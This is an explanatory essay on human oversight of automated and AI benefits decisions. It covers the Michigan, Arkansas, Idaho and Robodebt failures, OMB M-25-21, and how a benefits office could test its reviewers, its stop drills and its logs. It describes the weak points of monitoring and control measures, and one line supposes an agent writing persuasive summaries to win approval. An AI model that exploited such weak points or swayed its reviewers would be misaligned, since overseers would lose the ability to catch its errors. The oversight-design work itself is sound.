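In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared records and could accuse people of fraud without an employee's involvement. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. The penalty was four times the disputed amount. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that, according to a state review, 85% of the about 40,000 fraud findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,600 made with some human involvement.

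The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so human involvement didn't necessarily halve the error rate. But a 44% error rate is terrible for a process that included people.

In 2016 Arkansas started using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses still visited and answered a long list of questions, but they could no longer adjust the result. Some people lost many hours of care a week. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the litigation had exposed an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy.

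Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, participants won access to the formula and showed that the state had built it on unreliable data.

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's annual tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks. If someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half, the software spread the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights. This made it look as if the person had earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming benefits. The government had removed most of the human checks and left people to prove that they owed nothing. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

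| Case | Notice | Reasons | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan: *Bauserman* (2022) | People could seek damages for losing property without proper notice and a chance to respond | No ruling | No ruling; the agency had stopped fully automated fraud findings in 2015 |
| Arkansas: *Ledgerwood* (2017) | The state hadn't properly told the public about the algorithm when it made the rule | No ruling | No ruling |
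| Idaho: *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015 and 2016) | Letters had to explain why a budget had fallen | The formula was too unreliable to justify the cuts | Participants needed a fairer appeal, with help to use it |
| Australia: *Amato* (2019) | No ruling | Averaged income was not enough to establish a debt | No ruling |

The judges said the most about notice and reasons, where the law is old and the failures were obvious, and much less about human review. A benefits office can conclude from these cases that it must tell people what its agent did and be able to justify the result, but it can't learn from them how carefully a caseworker must check that result.

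The Idaho case comes closest to setting a standard for oversight, because the court examined whether the formula worked and whether people could realistically challenge it. The Arkansas case shows that a job title does not guarantee oversight, since the nurses took part throughout the process but had no power to change its result.

### Can anyone outside government enforce M-25-21?

Members of the public probably cannot enforce OMB's memorandum directly in court, because it creates no rights for them. In the footnote that states this, OMB also asks for the rest of the memorandum to stay in force if a court blocks one provision, so OMB expected some litigation.

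The Supreme Court has been reluctant to enforce this kind of document. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a woman lost a year of benefits after an official failed to follow the Social Security Administration's own manual. The Court held that the manual had no legal force. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), however, it had held that an agency must follow its own procedures, even strict internal ones, when people's rights are at stake. An applicant's lawyer would cite *Ruiz*, and the government would cite *Hansen* and the footnote.

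The memorandum directs agencies to "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that doesn't comply, which sounds like something a judge could order. The applicant would still have to persuade the judge that an OMB memorandum is binding law and that the office's oversight is unsuitable. The missing definition makes the second point particularly hard to prove.

She has a better chance if she challenges the decision in her own case and cites the memorandum as evidence. If the government itself considers human review a minimum safeguard, an office that skipped it without explanation looks arbitrary. Winning would normally get her the benefit or a new decision. She shouldn't expect damages like those in Michigan, because in *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to let people who had wrongly lost disability benefits sue federal officials for damages.

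Contracts give some outsiders more power. A company that loses a competition for a contract can protest if the agency ignored an oversight requirement in its solicitation. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue a vendor on the government's behalf if the vendor knowingly hid its breach of a material term to get paid. OMB's advice to label requirements as material therefore matters more than it might seem, although judges don't treat the label as conclusive. An applicant can't use either route merely because the AI agent mishandled her claim, but she can complain to the inspector general or ask her member of Congress to request a GAO review.

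### Learning from real cases

One advantage of developing a standard case by case is that people argue about what actually happened. Someone drafting a rule in advance would probably not have thought to mention the coding of cerebral palsy or an online account that someone had stopped checking. Lawyers in Arkansas and Idaho found out how the software worked because they could demand documents and question officials under oath. GSA also produced a more workable clause after vendors and advocates criticized two drafts.

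When court cases set the standard, people are harmed before it exists. Michigan's MiDAS software made automated fraud findings for about two years, and the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed only in 2022 that its victims could seek damages. Many of these disputes end in settlements, which don't create a rule that other agencies have to follow.

Like appeals, court cases overrepresent the errors that victims notice and want to fight. A standard built only from lawsuits would therefore cover notices in detail but include very little about unnoticed lapses or overpayments.

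Audits and contracts can give the standard content before anyone is harmed. An inspector general can review a sample of files in the agent's first month, and an office can refuse to buy an agent whose actions it can't log or stop. An agency that waits for a judge to explain "suitable" exposes its applicants to harm in the meantime, so it is better to put specific terms in the contract, then audit how the office uses the agent, and leave the courts to deal with what both have missed.

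## What would one agency have to show to prove compliance?

An inspector general who audits the benefits office will probably start by asking for its file on the agent, and OMB can ask for much of the same material. The office can't prove that its oversight is "suitable" while the word has no definition, but it can show what it decided, who accepted the risk and how many mistakes its reviewers catch, all of which an auditor can check.

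### What goes in the file

The first piece of evidence is the agent's inventory entry, which lists the problem the agent is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, whether it uses personal data, and the answers to OMB's questions about risk. The office can leave an entry out of the public inventory if the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide an administrative error.

The next step is the high-impact determination, where the office can simply record that the agent qualifies and that this covers the whole job. Finding that it doesn't qualify would take more work. In hiring, OPM expects agencies to base such a finding on their specific workflow, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

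The impact assessment will probably be the longest document. OMB requires the agency to compare the agent's expected benefit with the existing process, so the office should measure its own error rates and waiting times before the agent starts. If the expected savings in the cost analysis are based on three reviewers but the oversight plan needs 18, the independent reviewer should point that out before anyone signs.

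The file should next list the limits on each agent's authority. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October advise operators to define each agent's intended scope of action, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. For each limit, the file should identify the software rule that enforces it and include the rule's test results.

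The office should then name the people who oversee the agent, state what they can refuse or stop, and record how many cases each person handles in a day. M-25-21 requires the office to train and assess the agent's operators. Testing whether operators notice mistakes in realistic cases would assess them better than a quiz on the training slides.

The benefits office would also have to show test results for the agent itself. If an agency can't examine a vendor's code or model, OMB lets it query the service and observe the outputs. The office could run the agent on several hundred old applications for which experienced staff have already established the right answer.

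The office has no standard method to cite for its monitoring plan. NIST (2026), which drew on three workshops and a literature review, recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI after deployment. The plan should therefore explain who checks what, how often, and why the office expects that to be enough.

The incident plan can borrow from the October practices, which include severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Those practices mostly leave out ordinary mistakes, so for now the office needs its own rule for cases such as 50 wrongful refusals with a single cause. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering new guidance on malfunctions and other unintended actions. The plan should also include the vendor's duty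 to report problems. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on this, according to ExecutiveGov.

The last item is the appeal procedure. The office may not need a new one, because OMB lets an agency extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI. The file should include the notice that applicants receive and show that they can challenge a lapsed application.

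In the table, "only proposed" means that no current federal rule or guidance asks civilian agencies for the item.

| Item | What it should contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Purpose, outputs, vendor and answers on risk | Required now |
| High-impact determination | The finding and its scope | Required now |
| Impact assessment | Seven parts, including independent review and signed risk acceptance | Required now |
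| Authority limits | Permitted actions, data and systems | Recommended in voluntary guidance |
| Actions that need a person | A list with thresholds | Only proposed |
| Operator training and assessment | Training specific to the agent, with results | Required now |
| Named overseers | Names, powers and daily caseloads | Only proposed |
| Tests of the agent | Results on realistic cases before deployment | Required now |
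| Tests of the reviewers | The share of known errors they catch | Only proposed |
| Monitoring plan | Checks for errors, changes and adverse effects | Required now |
| Fail-safe | A way to limit harm when the agent fails | Required now, when practicable |
| Incident plan | Severity scores, drills and restart checks | Recommended in voluntary guidance |
| Appeal procedure | Notice, human review and a way to correct the result | Required now, when appropriate |

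### How many errors do the reviewers catch?

The office can find out by planting errors whose correct answers it knows:

1. A team separate from the reviewers collects mistakes from past cases and builds 200 test cases, each with one error.
2. Over 20 working days, software adds ten test cases a day to the reviewers' normal queue.
3. A technical block prevents any test case from sending money or a letter, whatever the reviewer decides.
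4. The team counts the errors that reviewers caught and sorts them by type.

Suppose the reviewers catch 160 of the 200. Their detection rate is 80%, but another 200 errors might have produced a slightly different result. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028

0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.028 ≈ 0.80 ± 0.055

So the true rate is probably between about 74% and 86%. If reviewers had caught 24 of only 30 planted errors, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from about 66% to 94%. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent of the others. If one tired reviewer was responsible for most of the misses, the real uncertainty is larger.

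An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. If the reviewers caught 140 of 150 wrong payment amounts but only 20 of 50 cases in which the agent overlooked an employer, they would have caught 80% of the errors overall but missed 60% of the second kind. The office should report both figures and decide beforehand what result it would accept, because OMB doesn't set a pass mark.

### How often is the agent wrong?

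Planted errors measure the reviewers. To measure the agent, an auditor can draw actions at random and check each against the original records. Suppose she checks 299 and finds no errors. If 1% of all the agent's actions were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in her sample would be just under 5%, and it would be smaller if the rate were higher. If she finds no errors, she can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If she finds one, she can only support a rate below about 1.6%. She has to report that result and can't keep drawing new samples until one has no errors.

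Even at that figure, the invented benefits office, whose agent takes 24,000 consequential actions a day, could still be making up to 240 mistakes a day. The 299 actions would also include only about five refusals, since the agent proposes 400 a day. To make the same claim about refusals, an office would need a separate sample of 299 refusals.

The auditor can also miss errors. If she notices only 80% of the errors in her sample, finding none supports an error rate below 1.25%. She would need to check 373 actions to support a rate below 1%.

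### What these tests miss

Neither test is good at finding rare, severe errors. If the agent made a severe mistake in one action out of 10,000, this office would see two or three a day, but a random sample of 299 actions would have only about a 3% chance of including one. The office has to look for these mistakes deliberately, for example by testing the agent on applicants who have just left hospital, changed their name or lost their home.

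Reviewers may also behave differently when they know about the test. It seems fair to tell them that the office plants errors, but not when or in which cases. They might still learn to recognize the test cases, especially if the fake applicants all have recent case numbers.

A second team can check for this by reexamining cases that reviewers approved in ordinary weeks. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, about four in every 1,000 approved cases should still be wrong. If the team finds 15 per 1,000, either the reviewers did better in the test than they usually do or the agent makes more mistakes than the office thought.

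An out-of-date wage database would mislead the agent, the reviewer and the auditor alike, so some errors will come to light only through appeals.

### Stop times and override rates

A stop-time drill measures how much the agent can do before people bring it under control. A manager gives the order when the team isn't expecting it, preferably once at a weekend, and the office records when:

- the first warning appeared
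- somebody ordered the stop
- the agent's last action went through
- pending payments and applicants' deadlines were on hold

If the agent works around the clock, 24,000 actions a day is about 17 a minute, so it would take about 200 more during a 12-minute stop. Noticing the problem may take much longer. If nobody notices for six hours, the agent will have taken 6,000 actions before timing in the drill would normally begin. The file should report both the time to notice the problem and the time to stop the agent.

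MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that an agent's failures could happen faster than people can respond to them. Some stops should therefore be automatic. The October practices call for a shutdown policy that covers monitoring outages, so in one drill the agency should switch off the monitor and check whether the agent halts.

Override rates are easier to collect, but a low rate is ambiguous. Consider two offices whose reviewers each wrongly reverse 1% of correct proposals:

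| For every 1,000 proposals | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 16 |
| Correct proposals reversed | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Errors missed | 4 | 84 |

The override rates are almost the same, even though the second office misses 21 times as many errors. Planted errors would reveal the difference, because reviewers would catch about 80% of them in the first office and 16% in the second.

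A sudden change in the override rate is more informative than the rate itself. If overrides fall by half the week after a vendor updates the model, the office should find out whether the agent improved or started writing more persuasive summaries. It shouldn't set a target for the override rate, because reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

### Which logs and prompts must the office keep?

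The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026) is the main federal advice on this. Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies' records officers on 21 August. It covers five common uses of AI, in which a person asks for research, a summary, a draft, a meeting record or an edit. None involves an agent that takes actions, so applying the guidance to the benefits agent requires some interpretation.

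Using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record. What matters is what the agency does with the material, for instance whether it relies on it for a decision, circulates it or makes it part of an agency system. For the benefits agent, that probably means:

- **Letters, decisions and case entries** are records, and the office must keep them as long as it would if an employee had written them.
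- **Queries and results behind a decision** are probably records once the office saves them and relies on them.
- **The office's standing instructions to the agent** are probably records too, since the National Archives includes code and algorithms that an agency writes for its own AI.
- **Logs that reviewers or investigators use** become records when the office captures them for that purpose.
- **Logs that nobody uses** may not be records, because merely storing an audit trail isn't enough.
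- **A caseworker's private question to the agent** isn't a record if she asks it only for her own convenience and nobody acts on the answer.

The rules on deletion allow an agency to destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. An office might treat a wage query as a step toward a refusal letter and delete it once the letter goes out. An applicant who appeals would then have no way to prove that the agent searched for the wrong person.

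The National Archives also expects agencies' retention policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by the government's actions. The safer reading is that an agency should keep the full chain of queries in the case file for as long as it keeps the file.

Logs of refused requests are another weak point. These requests can be an early sign of trouble, but no decision relies on a request that the software blocked, so the log entry may not count as a record. The office should therefore set its own minimum period for keeping logs. Parnes cites an incident that OpenAI reported to Australia 84 days after it happened and another that Google took roughly four months to confirm. A 90-day limit would have expired before Google confirmed the second incident.

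The guidance covers only records law. If the office reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant material even if it isn't a federal record. Some AI tools delete data quickly or keep it only in logs that an administrator has to set up (National Law Review, *Litigation Minute*, 2026), so an office that waits until the first complaint to check its settings may already have lost the evidence.

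People may also request the logs under the Freedom of Information Act. No federal appeals court has directly decided whether the law covers AI conversation histories, according to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*. An earlier ruling excluded automatic browser histories that agencies neither used nor controlled. An office that uses its agent's logs to check decisions would have trouble claiming the same exclusion, but it should use them anyway. Exemptions could still protect applicants' personal details.

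### Which changes mean starting again?

The impact assessment must include procedures for reassessing the agent after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier "evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". A significant change in context, scope or purpose also counts.

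OMB gives no examples for agents. A sensible reading for the benefits office might be:

| Change | Reassess? |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Yes, unless a repeat of the original tests shows no meaningful difference |
| The agent gets a tool for changing bank details | Yes |
| The payment limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | Yes |
| The agent starts handling a second benefit | Yes |
| The office stops requiring approval for refusals | Yes |
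| The office cuts its reviewers from 18 to nine | Yes, because the same agent now works under weaker supervision |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a letter | No |

The staffing example is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the software, but the definition also includes the conditions of use. A detection rate measured with 18 reviewers could be misleading after half of them have left.

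Small changes can also add up. If the office raises a $500 payment limit by $100 five times, each increase may look minor, but together they double the limit. The office should therefore compare every new version with the last one it assessed in full.

The office can reassess a change only if it knows about it. OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes to a system after deployment, but requiring the vendor to announce them is simpler. The office could also stay with a fixed model. FedScoop reported that Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only specific models so that it can trust what they will produce.

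The office decides whether a change is significant, so a manager under pressure could call almost any change minor. Writing the triggers into the original file would make that harder.

### How much work is this?

No source seems to have measured how long it takes to prepare such a file. The testing is easier to estimate for the invented office. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to build each planted error, two minutes for a reviewer to handle it, and ten minutes for an auditor to check each sampled action:

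| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Build 200 planted errors | 67 |
| Review them | 7 |
| Check 299 random actions | 50 |
| Check 299 refusals | 50 |
| Total for one round | About 173 |

Four rounds of testing a year would take about 700 hours. The office's 18 reviewers spend about 27,000 hours a year on review, so testing would add less than 3%. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out whether their reviews do any good.

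The burden is heavier for a department with many systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact AI uses, more than any other agency, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. At a guess of 100 hours per file, the department would need about 12 people working for a year. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so the department could probably reuse parts of many files.

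An agency that candidly classifies its systems as high-impact also takes on more work than one that finds reasons to avoid the label. FedScoop found that the number of high-impact uses disclosed varies substantially between agencies.

Testing also causes delays. FedScoop's commentary *The White House wants quicker AI adoption. Can agencies make it happen?* argues that tools can spend months in evaluation while they continue to change, so employees get products that are already out of date. This is a good reason to make tests short and repeatable, but a weaker reason to skip them, because test results become unreliable sooner when an agent changes often.

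### Can paperwork replace oversight?

An office could easily answer OMB's multiple-choice questions favorably and file a signed assessment while its caseworkers approve refusals they haven't read. Preparing the documents may even make review worse if it takes experienced staff away from cases. The documents also give managers something to show after a failure, whether or not anyone used them beforehand.

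This is a strong objection to a file full of descriptions. Measured results are harder to dismiss, but an office can still ignore them, so it should decide in advance what a bad result would change. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the planted errors in one type of case, the office might commit to taking those cases away from the agent and returning them only after the reviewers pass a new test.

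OMB's memo M-25-21 provides a basis for this. It requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but doesn't define that level. If the office writes down its own figure before the first test, an auditor can later check whether the agent lost any authority when the reviewers fell short of it.
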